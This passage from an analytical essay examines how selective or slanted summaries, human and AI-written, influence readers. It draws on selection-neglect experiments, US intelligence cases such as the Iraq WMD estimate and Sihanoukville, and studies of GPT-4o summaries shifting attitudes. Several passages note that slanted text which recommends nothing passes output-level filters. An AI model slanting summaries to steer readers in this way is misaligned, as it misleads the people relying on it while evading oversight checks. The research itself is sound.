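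### Whether people notice what is missing

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested the last condition on the list, that readers think about missing evidence, in a very simple setting. Participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They earned more money for closer estimates.

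Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every one of the other five that agreed with the guess, and added numbers that disagreed only when necessary to show three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Anyone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every missing number was below 100, and that such numbers average 70.

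Seventy-four people did the task in this form. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers, plus a 70 for each missing number that was low and a 130 for each that was high. Both groups had the same information, so any difference between them came from whether the missing numbers were visible.

In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The correct estimate was 110, which is the average when each of the two missing numbers is counted as 70. The control group estimated 109.8 on average, and the other group estimated 119.4.

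Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who accounts for the missing numbers correctly, to 1, for someone who averages only the numbers shown. Hiding some of the numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. About half of the participants given selected numbers followed a stable pattern, and 87 per cent of these either accounted for the missing numbers exactly or ignored them completely. If readers of AI summaries divide in the same way, a moderate average effect could conceal a split between readers who fully correct for the selection and readers who take the summary at face value.

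Most of those who went wrong had the necessary skill. When Enke asked participants directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, nearly 80 per cent answered correctly. The missing numbers apparently did not come to mind. In a separate treatment, a one-line hint drawing attention to the numbers the computer had not shown reduced mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers easier to average also reduced neglect, by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the missing ones were just as hard to infer. Enke's explanation is that people busy with the arithmetic have less attention left for what they cannot see. By the same reasoning, a dense summary might make its reader less likely to think about the other thirty-five reports, and a line stating how many it omits might help.

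Some participants first completed six similar rounds and learned the true average and their earnings after each pair, but this feedback did not reduce their neglect of the missing numbers. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants also saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, and most kept their own estimates.

Enke's information source was a computer following a fixed rule. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, put a person in that role. A sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver without that information then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas unravelling would have led nearly all of them to disclose. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were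 accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

That last finding is more hopeful than Enke's, but it may not help with summaries of intelligence or drug trials. Policymakers who read about a possible attack may wait months to learn whether the warning was right, and even then they seldom find out what the summary omitted.

People make similar mistakes when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants in an investment game could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. They showed strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This suggests that accidental slant in a sample can also mislead readers.

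The experiments support one step of the argument well, namely that many people fail to allow for missing evidence even when they know the rule that removed it. Readers of an AI summary usually don't know the rule, which should make the inference harder. But the participants in Bonn had no other source of information, no expertise in the subject and only a few euros at stake. Experiments with real summaries are needed to measure the size of the effect in those cases.

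### Setting the question before weighing the evidence

In the ten-report example, the policymaker was already asking whether an attack was coming, and the summary affected only the answer. A researcher at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's in-house journal in June 2026 that generative AI influences analysts before they draw any conclusion, by affecting how they frame a problem and which options they consider. In the researcher's view, earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data or faster processing and left the reasoning to them, whereas generative AI also proposes hypotheses, summarises and builds narratives.

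The researcher compares this with the influence of a human colleague, who can change how a group thinks about a problem without proposing an answer. An AI system can do this at every stage of the work and to many analysts at once. The article warns that analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, accept it uncritically under time pressure, and drift towards the most common interpretation. It recommends that agencies mark which parts of an analysis came from AI, record the prompts, and use several models so that analysts don't all reach the same view.

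The article adds a plausible mechanism but supports it only with argument. It reports no experiment and no measure of how often AI has changed the way analysts frame a problem, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is. The mechanism is close to what Kendall meant in 1949 by the "pictures" in leaders' heads.

Under Bayes's rule, a reader who gets new evidence moves probability between the explanations they are considering, and can't give any to an explanation that hasn't occurred to them. A summary could therefore shape a decision by influencing which explanations the reader considers. Suppose the troops near the border are there to support a coup in their own capital. If the summary presents all ten reports as evidence for or against an attack, the policymaker may weigh every report correctly and never think of a coup.

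## The case that decision-makers are hard to steer, and the intelligence record

The policymaker in the last example had only the summary to go on. Real policymakers usually have convictions and other sources too, and some have followed an issue for longer than the analyst who briefs them on it. People who doubt that summaries have much power therefore expect readers who have already decided to ignore a slanted one, and readers who know the subject to notice the slant.

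### Policymakers who overrule their analysts

Davis calls policymakers "the national security analysts of last resort" because they insist on having the final word. They seldom dispute plain facts, such as what a foreign leader said on television yesterday, but they do fight over incomplete evidence. Davis describes officials who raise or lower the standard of proof depending on whether a judgment helps their policy, and a slanted summary will not easily move such readers. When an analyst's reliable evidence undermined an administration initiative, one official replied that it would not secure a murder conviction in an American court. William Casey, a former director of central intelligence, lowered the standard on Soviet support for terrorism, insisting that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

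Some decision-makers also suspect slant everywhere. Davis mentions a senior official who complained that every assessment critical of an administration initiative amounted to policymaking by analysts, because it gave Congress a reason to deny the initiative funding.

Policymakers may also decide before they consult any analysis. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, credits the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin with noticing that many academics assume policymakers read the formal intelligence before choosing a course. Marrin's 2017 article on the subject is titled *Why Strategic Intelligence Analysis has Limited Influence on American Foreign Policy*.

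Insiders have said much the same about National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that US intelligence agencies produce jointly. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 review by former senior officials that found estimates had historically "not carried great weight in policy deliberations", with few exceptions, although their readers often used them to promote their own agendas. People interviewed for Brookings' *The U.S. Intelligence Community and Foreign Policy* (2009) complained that estimates are often too late, too long and too detailed for senior readers. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, considers many estimates accurate and influential, but he concedes that although they are supposed to make policymakers wiser, in practice they often don't.

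Paul Pillar, another scholar of intelligence, hints that deliberate slanting by analysts should be rare because it is risky and self-defeating. Warner finds this plausible but points out that, by the same reasoning, policymakers would rarely distort intelligence, and they do it anyway. He compares this to drunk driving, which people risk because they expect to get away with it.

### Politicisation from above and below

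*Politicisation* is the distortion of intelligence by policy preferences. It is top-down when policymakers cause it and bottom-up when analysts do. Most scholars have studied the top-down kind. Warner, a historian at the US Defense Department, examined the bottom-up kind and concluded that nobody knows how common it is. Presidents who accuse analysts of slanting their work have their own interests, and the analysts deny doing so.

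The known cases are also a poor sample. If a slant succeeds completely, historians have nothing to investigate, so the recorded cases are mostly ones in which somebody noticed. They probably make readers look more alert than they are. They also tend to be large failures, which makes slant look more harmful than it usually is. Because of these distortions, it helps to ask of each case what the slant was, whether the reader noticed it and what it changed.

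### Sihanoukville, 1965–70

From late 1966, Chinese weapons for communist forces in South Vietnam came through Sihanoukville, a seaport in Cambodia, which was officially neutral during the Vietnam War. The CIA's Office of Economic Research maintained that most such supplies travelled overland, down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. US military commands disagreed, and an article reprinted in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Author's Guide* (2025) credits military intelligence with far more accurate estimates of the tonnage.

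Ahern (2004), in *Good Questions, Wrong Answers*, a history written for the CIA, explains how the error lasted. The analysts had good reason to be sceptical at first, because some early reports described an arms traffic that did not begin until two years later. But the reports improved. In 1967 agents gave plausible accounts of secret shipments, including a convoy loaded at a Cambodian army depot, and in October 1968 a French adviser at the port told a source that 20,000 tons of munitions had passed through since early July. The economists did not think this was enough to abandon their model. One analyst had distrusted agents' reports since serving in Saigon, where a case officer had believed an agent's story about guerrillas tunnelling under an air base with a Soviet machine. A desk officer who noticed how little interest the economists took in such reports brought them to a senior colleague,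 who agreed that they deserved more attention.

The slant therefore lay in selection and emphasis. The estimates gave too little weight to the agents' reports and too much to the analysts' assumption that Cambodia's prince, Norodom Sihanouk, would not risk his country's neutrality. In March 1970 army officers overthrew him, and one of them gave the CIA the port's records. According to *Cambodia's Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70* (Mobley, 2024), the agency eventually obtained more than 12,000 further pages. It gave up its position in the late summer of 1970.

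President Richard Nixon had distrusted the CIA for some time. In June 1969 he told intelligence officers to separate facts from opinions in their briefings, since he was "the one who has to form the opinion". In July 1970 he told an advisory board that people who write intelligence reports sometimes "do not actually lie; instead, they slant the report" to give their own views extra emphasis. He thought the CIA might have done this deliberately over Sihanoukville, and he wanted those responsible fired. A report that slants without lying, as he described, is the kind of text that passes an output-level guardrail.

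Nixon was partly right. Some of the surviving participants Ahern interviewed had been convinced that the military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia, and they were determined not to give it an excuse. In a passage Warner quotes, Ahern concludes that the analysts' intellectual biases "were reinforced by the intrusion of policy preferences". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw the same fault on both sides. In his account, officials who favoured attacking communist bases in Cambodia stressed the port's importance, and those who opposed the attacks played it down.

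If the analysts hoped to keep the war out of Cambodia, they failed. Nixon began secretly bombing the bases there in March 1969 and sent in ground troops in the spring of 1970, both before the CIA changed its mind. He already had the military's rival estimate and thought little of the agency. This case supports the view that policymakers are hard to steer.

The error may have done more harm in decisions where nobody disputed the estimate. Ahern thinks that accurate information about the port traffic would have helped Washington understand enemy strength much better before the Tet offensive of early 1968. He adds that a campaign to cut off munitions could hardly succeed while it ignored almost the only source for the more populous half of South Vietnam. Officials planning air strikes on supply routes had less reason than Nixon to suspect that the estimate had been shaped to support a policy.

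Kent expected policymakers to punish analysts who slanted their work, and they did. Kissinger blamed the CIA, and Nixon demanded "a real shakeup", though the agency's director, Richard Helms, prevented a purge. For years afterwards, when the CIA disagreed with the Pentagon, the White House would ask Helms, "What about Sihanoukville?" But the punishment came more than three years after the traffic began, and only because a coup gave the United States access to the port's records.

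### The Iran estimate of 2007

On 3 December 2007, the US government released the key judgments from the front of a new intelligence estimate on Iran. The first, made with high confidence, was that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program" (Treverton, 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*). Two years earlier, the agencies had judged with equally high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

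The rest of that opening sentence said that Iran was at least keeping the option open. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapons design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment Iran had declared. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) calls the footnote a "bombshell". The diplomat Dennis Ross argued that producing the nuclear material was the hard part of making a bomb and turning it into a weapon was comparatively easy. If he was right, the opening words reported a halt in the easier part, and readers had to reach the footnote to learn that the harder part could continue.

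Warner reports that President George W. Bush accepted the evidence but thought the wording exaggerated Iran's restraint just as American diplomats were trying to build pressure on the country. Bush wondered whether the analysts were overcorrecting for their mistakes on Iraq and wrote that he hoped they "weren't trying to influence policy". He expected the finding to leak, so he ordered its release to limit the damage.

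The estimate still had an effect despite his suspicion. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, judged that the estimate had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and considers it uncertain how far the release changed US policy. Bush's own view of Iran seems to have changed very little, but Congress, allied governments and the public had also read the opening words. A president needs their support, and they may be misled by a summary even when he is not.

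It is harder to say whether the key judgments were slanted in the sense used here, because that depends on the full estimate and the reports behind it, which the government kept secret. Bush is a well-placed witness, but he had a policy to defend.

### Iraq: from the estimate to the public paper

The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons allows a much closer comparison, because investigators later set several versions of the same analysis side by side. In the estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found almost none of this. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the 2005 report of the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) traced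 what had gone wrong.

Most of the failure happened before anyone wrote a summary, because the agencies had little evidence and some of it was invented. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, almost all their information on mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who was a fabricator. A faithful summary would still have been wrong about Iraq, but it would have shown readers how much doubt the analysts had. Each shorter version showed less of that doubt.

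The estimate's key judgments left out some of the doubt expressed in its main text. They stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that this line would have been more accurate with one of the caveats from the main text. A State Department analyst said that more time would have let the key judgments better reflect "what was in the back of the book", and added that many readers never get that far. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length. The WMD Commission thought that this length gave the impression of plentiful evidence and encouraged people to rely on the key judgments alone.

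Counting agencies also concealed a disagreement. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the key judgments reported that "most agencies" saw this as compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. The count was accurate but a misleading guide to expert opinion. The majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from all sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee points out that the four agencies that do weigh such evidence split two against two. One of the two dissenters was the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts.

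Three days after the estimate, the CIA's director, George Tenet, published an unclassified white paper for the public. It followed the key judgments closely, with changes that the Senate committee listed one by one:

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
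| Drones | Probably for biological agents; the Air Force disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts believe they are probably for biological agents; no footnote |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable; refers readers to the State Department's different view | Probable; no different view |
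| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq would attempt one if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The people responsible gave ordinary reasons for several of these changes. The officer in charge of the draft had told colleagues to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author, and readers would not know who "we" were. He considered this a point of style and thought the heading "key judgments" made the uncertainty clear. The drafters left out the names of dissenting agencies because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would believe. They left out the section on when Iraq would use its weapons partly because it was not in the paper's original assignment.

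Nearly every change made Iraq look more dangerous or the agencies more certain, though none of the reasons for the changes required an intention to mislead. The committee showed that the drafters had alternatives. A 1998 white paper used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

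A filter that blocked recommendations would have let the white paper through, because it did not call for an invasion. Citizens reading it could not have known that a footnote was missing, but senators with access to the classified version could, and several Democrats demanded the release of passages that the public paper lacked. Warner recounts that within days Tenet cleared a letter containing some of these passages, and that newspapers presented the letter as contradicting Bush. Warner suspects that some critics had wanted the estimate partly to discredit the policy, and he proposes, only as a hypothesis, that this use of intelligence by a policy's opponents is a third kind of politicisation.

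### Whether the Iraq estimate changed any votes

Senators, not the administration, requested the estimate in September 2002, and Tenet agreed reluctantly. Senator Richard Durbin, who asked first, later wrote that the president, the vice president and other leading officials had already reached their conclusions. Marrin's point applies well to these officials, since an estimate completed in October could hardly have produced convictions they held in September.

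The estimate could have influenced Congress, because the Senate received it ten days before voting to authorise force. The Congressional Research Service treats its effect on that vote as an open question. The resolution also cited Iraq's violations of United Nations resolutions, its repression of civilians and its support for terrorists, so some members would probably have voted for it even without the estimate.

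An earlier vote is clearer evidence that omitted information can matter. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators, including the chairmen of the intelligence and armed services committees, voted against authorising the war largely because of these predictions. The ground war ended within days, with relatively few American casualties. A former staff member explained that the intelligence committee had received no assessment of American forces against Iraqi ones, and had not learned, for instance, that the United States would use stealth aircraft.

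These senators were experienced and had access to secrets, but they did not realise what the assessments omitted. Sam Nunn, who chaired the armed services committee, later said that the vote had hurt his credibility and ended any thoughts he had of running for president. The omission also had an innocent cause, since intelligence agencies assess foreign forces and do not normally compare them with American plans. The senators' side lost the vote, so the slant steered some voters without changing the result.

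### Headlines and repetition in the daily briefs

Senior officials had been reading about Iraq long before the estimate. The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that the president and a few others receive each morning, and a companion publication, the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, goes to more people. The WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report* calls these articles even more misleading than the estimate. They were "more alarmist and less nuanced", though the underlying intelligence was not markedly different. Their "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition" gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

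The Commission identified several faults in the articles it saw. Some titles were more alarmist than the text. Some articles attributed a claim to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one. Others dismissed contrary information as a "cover story" without justifying the label, and some used material from a source whom the agencies had identified as a fabricator months earlier. When later reports cast doubt on earlier ones, people who had read the original claim did not always find out.

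Repetition matters because readers may count one informant several times, as in the example of the possible attack. If a single report should double the odds that Iraq has a certain weapon, and five articles on different mornings all rest on it, a reader who takes the articles for independent reports will multiply the odds by 32 instead of 2. Each article could summarize the report fairly, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the slant in the series.

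Headlines can influence readers through their position as well as their framing, because a busy reader sees them first and may read little else. The WMD Commission proposed replacing them with labels of two or three words, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", that would give officials the topic of an article but no conclusion. One senior intelligence officer told the Commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised when a longer report gave a different picture from the daily brief.

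Policymakers' own interests could add to the distortion. An official who read an alarming article would ask the briefer a question, and the answer would come back as another article. The WMD Commission explains that one reader's persistent interest could generate a large volume of material and make the topic seem more important to other readers than it was. Strong convictions may protect officials against a summary that contradicts them, but they could also lead to more summaries on the same theme. An AI system that chose material based on its user's earlier questions could create a similar loop.

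These findings are stronger evidence that the briefings were slanted than that they steered decisions. The Commission saw only a limited cross-section of the briefs on Iraq and had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence. The White House refused to show the Senate committee any daily briefs. The Commission told Bush in its letter that his briefings had "overstated the case", but because of these limits, neither inquiry could measure how much the briefings had influenced him.

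Colin Powell, the secretary of state, is the best example of a reader who tried to resist. Before presenting the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, he worked to remove questionable claims from his speech. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but the WMD Commission found that these never reached Powell. Brookings describes his rule for briefers, which held them responsible if he acted on what they said they knew and did not know, and held him responsible if he acted on what they thought likely. The rule depends on briefers reporting what they don't know, and Powell, despite his seniority, motive and staff, could not allow for a weakness that nobody had mentioned to him.

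### Pressure from above and the reports nobody writes

Both inquiries looked for top-down politicisation in the Iraq case. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Analysts told the WMD Commission the same, but the commission added that they had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly.

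Analysts may not recognise such influence in themselves, and they have reasons not to admit it. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee, a former CIA analyst who briefed a vice president, makes a rare confession. In Baghdad in 2005, a general who was due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at Curlee's laptop and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising. Curlee printed what remained. The general did not need to falsify anything or recommend a course of action, and the president could not have noticed that a graph was missing.

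Curlee's main argument concerns retaliation. In January 2025, Curlee, then at the White House, relayed its request that the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint intelligence estimates, assess whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The council concluded that Venezuela's president had not directed the gang to enter. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, denounced the finding, and her chief of staff pressed the council's acting head to "rethink" it. He refused and lost his job.

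Other dismissals followed, along with revocations of the security clearances that intelligence officers need to do their jobs. The CIA also withdrew 19 finished reports. Curlee thinks analysts who watch this learn to keep quiet and withhold warnings. Curlee writes that during the war with Iran, the White House seemed surprised that Tehran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz.

The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee accepts that a CIA review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed timetable. The dismissals are much better documented than the analysts' silence. Curlee does not identify a particular warning about the strait that an analyst suppressed, and officials can also be surprised because they ignored a warning. Silence leaves no report for anyone to find, which makes it both effective and hard to prove.

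If frightened analysts leave a conclusion out of every report, even a faithful AI summary will omit it, and checking the summary against the reports cannot reveal the omission.

### Experiments on officials

Nobody can rerun a historical case with a different summary to see whether the same official would have decided differently. Experiments can test this, but with simpler choices. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with members of the public. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers framed the options. The politicians were also more inclined than the public to stick with a policy described as the status quo and to persist with a failing one after investing in it.

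The last two results partly support the view that politicians are hard to move, but the resistance seems to come from attachment to existing policy, which can make someone ignore a fair summary as well as a slanted one. That attachment could also give framing a large effect, because the writer of a summary often decides which option to describe as the current policy.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more receptive to gathering further information, than those who received them in words. The way an assessment expresses doubt can therefore affect what experienced people want to do, which suggests that the caveats missing from the Iraq white paper mattered for more than style.

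Neither experiment tested a summary of a large set of documents. Participants also answered alone, without the staff, rivals and weeks of argument involved in a real decision. Discussion with others could correct one person's error, or spread it if everyone had read the same brief.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about how much a slanted summary can change a reader's decision. Nixon and Bush resisted estimates that conflicted with what they already believed, while Nunn and Powell relied on assessments whose gaps they could not see. If decision-makers are hard to steer, slanted AI summaries should have small effects, especially on readers who know the subject or have a settled opinion. If the selection of information shapes decisions, the effects should be substantial even when readers can consult other sources, because many will not do so. Experiments that give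 comparable readers different summaries of the same material can test both predictions.

People also disagree about whether AI summaries are slanted when nobody has asked for a slant. The economists who misjudged Sihanoukville had a favourite model and, in some cases, a policy to protect. An AI model may have no comparable preference, or it may have picked up consistent habits in training. If its errors are random in direction, they will mislead individual readers without pushing thousands of decisions the same way. Defenders of a simple ban could then accept that readers are easily influenced and still consider the risk modest.

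The remaining dispute is about remedies. If ordinary care is enough, telling readers to be cautious should work about as well as more elaborate remedies. If it isn't, the options are to make readers reason more systematically, compare summaries with their sources, or supply a rival account. The senators who caught the omissions in the Iraq white paper could compare it with the classified estimate, and Nixon had the military's rival figures on Sihanoukville. Most readers of AI summaries will have neither the source nor a rival account unless someone provides one.

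## How far slanted AI summaries move their readers

In experiments on AI summaries, researchers randomly assign readers to different versions and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the summaries caused the difference.

Researchers often express the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A common rule of thumb calls a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Whether a shift of a given size would change a decision also depends on how close the decision was.

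### Two summaries of the same search results

The cleanest test of selection used mock search pages. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues wrote twelve short search results on each of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic, four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Each of 2,004 American adults saw the results for one topic in random order. About four-fifths also saw a 100-word summary of those results by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had been instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

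The summary of raw milk's benefits covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrients. It did not tell anyone to drink raw milk, so a filter that blocks recommendations would have let it through. The summaries gave readers no information that the control group lacked, because they drew only on the results page and presented only one side of it.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's side, compared with the control group.

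| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (good or bad, wise or foolish) | 0.38 points (*d* = 0.25) | 0.40 points (*d* = 0.27) |
| Intention to consume the product | 0.15 points (*d* = 0.09), within chance | 0.35 points (*d* = 0.21) |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 points (*d* = 0.04), within chance | 0.34 points (*d* = 0.23) |

The summaries shifted readers' attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, but only the summary of harms clearly shifted intentions and policy support. Readers of the two summaries ended up 0.77 points apart on attitudes, or about half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the benefits summary was more favourable than roughly 70 per cent of readers of the harms summary, although both groups were shown the same twelve results.

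Access to the sources did not stop the slanted summaries from influencing readers. The omitted results were on the same page, and a careful reader could have noticed that the summary covered only one side. Participants with a summary spent no longer on the page than the others, so they may have read less of the original material. Repetition could also explain part of the effect, since they saw the same four results twice.

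Participants had little reason to be careful. The links did not work, the websites were fictitious, and participants were paid a dollar for a study that took a median of four and a half minutes. Xu and colleagues also had no group that read a balanced summary, which would have been the best comparison for a slanted one. But the two summaries moved attitudes in opposite directions, so the mere presence of a summary can't explain the result.

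### Accurate histories with a political lean

Framing is harder to isolate, because a writer who changes the emphasis usually changes the selection too. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested the two together. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accounts by GPT-4o, which wrote one version as a historian and teacher, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. The AI accounts were factually accurate.

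Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | *d* = 0.14 |
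| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | *d* = 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | *d* = −0.13 |

The default account matters most for the argument about guardrails, because nobody had asked for a slant. It had half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. Shu and colleagues overstate the 0.1-point move from 3.47 to 3.57 when they describe it as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning somewhat liberal.

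The default result is also the least secure of the three. When the researchers analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they detected no effect of the default account in any group. That alone would mean little, because small effects are hard to detect in small groups. But they also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. Readers as a whole cannot have moved if no group did, so the group findings are in tension with the overall result.

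Wikipedia is an imperfect baseline too, since its accounts may themselves be slanted. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem, because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the gap between the two kinds of summary in the search experiment. Both figures measure the distance between two opposite slants rather than between a slanted text and a fair one.

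### What a *d* of 0.14 means for one reader and one vote

An effect of this size is very hard to notice in a single reader. An average shift of a tenth of a point could mean that every reader moved by a tenth, or that one in ten moved by a whole point and the rest didn't move. In Enke's experiment with the hidden numbers, most people with a stable pattern either corrected completely or not at all, so an uneven shift is quite possible here too.

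If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default AI account would be more liberal than about 56 of every 100 readers of the Wikipedia account, compared with 50 if the two accounts had the same effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the AI account would be the more liberal of the two about 54 times in 100. That is close to chance, so a conversation with someone would give little indication of which account they had read.

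The effect on a decision depends on how many people are near the dividing line. If 100 readers are evenly split on a proposal, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations brings the number in favour to about 56. If only ten were in favour to begin with, the same shift brings the number to about 13. The summary could therefore get the evenly split proposal passed, but the other would still fail.

If the hospital committee has nine members who vote independently, and each is as likely to vote for the new drug as against it, the drug has a 50 per cent chance of a majority. If a slanted summary makes each member 56 per cent likely to vote for it, the chance of a majority rises to about 64 per cent. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the search experiment, would raise the chance to about 73 per cent.

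This arithmetic is only an illustration, because it treats an opinion as a vote and ignores discussion. It also assumes every member reads the same summary. If the nine members read summaries that leaned in random directions, the shifts would tend to cancel out. A small, consistent slant therefore matters more for groups that share a summary than its effect on one reader suggests.

### Reading the summary first

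AI summaries often appear above the material they condense, which should increase their influence if readers anchor on what they see first. Xu and colleagues tested this by putting some summaries at the top of the search page and others in the middle. The top position slightly strengthened the effect on attitudes, by a *d* of 0.17 for summaries of harms and 0.10 for summaries of benefits, though the second difference could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

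Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a much stronger effect of order. They asked 278 Americans to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description and rated the product on five-point scales. Half of them then read an AI summary of customers' opinions, rated the product again, read four customer reviews and gave a third rating. The other half read the reviews before the summary.

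The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and every participant saw all four combinations. The researchers made the opposite version of each summary by reversing the judgments in the one on Amazon's page, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow. On average, a summary moved attitude ratings 0.64 points in its own direction and willingness-to-buy ratings 0.61 points. The effect differed greatly between kinds of summary, as shown here for a reader whose previous rating was average.

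| AI summary | Shift in attitude, in points | Shift in willingness to buy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, read before the reviews | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Negative, read after the reviews | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Positive, read before the reviews | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Positive, read after the reviews | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Customer reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them before or after the AI summary. Participants moved further towards the reviews when these contradicted the summary, but the contradiction added very little to the summary's own influence. An AI summary read first left a strong impression, but four original reviews could still change it.

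Order may have mattered so much more in the second experiment because of how readers saw the sources. On a search page, readers can look at everything at once and start wherever they like. Wang and colleagues showed each source separately and asked for a rating in between. Committing to a rating may anchor readers more strongly to what they saw first, and a reader who has already seen four reviews also has less to learn from a summary.

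The researchers' figure of 0.6 points does not measure how far slant moves readers. Half the participants had read only the seller's description before the summary, so it was reasonable for them to revise their ratings after learning that customers were disappointed. The summaries were also wholly positive or wholly negative, and the researchers concede that real ones are more measured. The study compared each participant's rating with that person's earlier one, not with the ratings of people who had read a fair summary. People who answer the same question three times may also feel they ought to change their answer.

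The correction works only if people go on to read the originals. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether they do in a field experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. According to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, more than 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. Some saw Google's results with AI summaries and others saw the same results without them. The summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by about 40 per cent and made searches about a third more likely to end without the user leaving Google.

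Many of the missing clicks were probably harmless, because someone checking when a shop closes doesn't need a second source. But the study, which took place in people's own browsers, suggests that readers often don't open the sources that could correct a first impression, even when those sources are one click away. A hospital committee with forty trial reports to read has even more reason to stop at the summary than someone choosing a dog leash.

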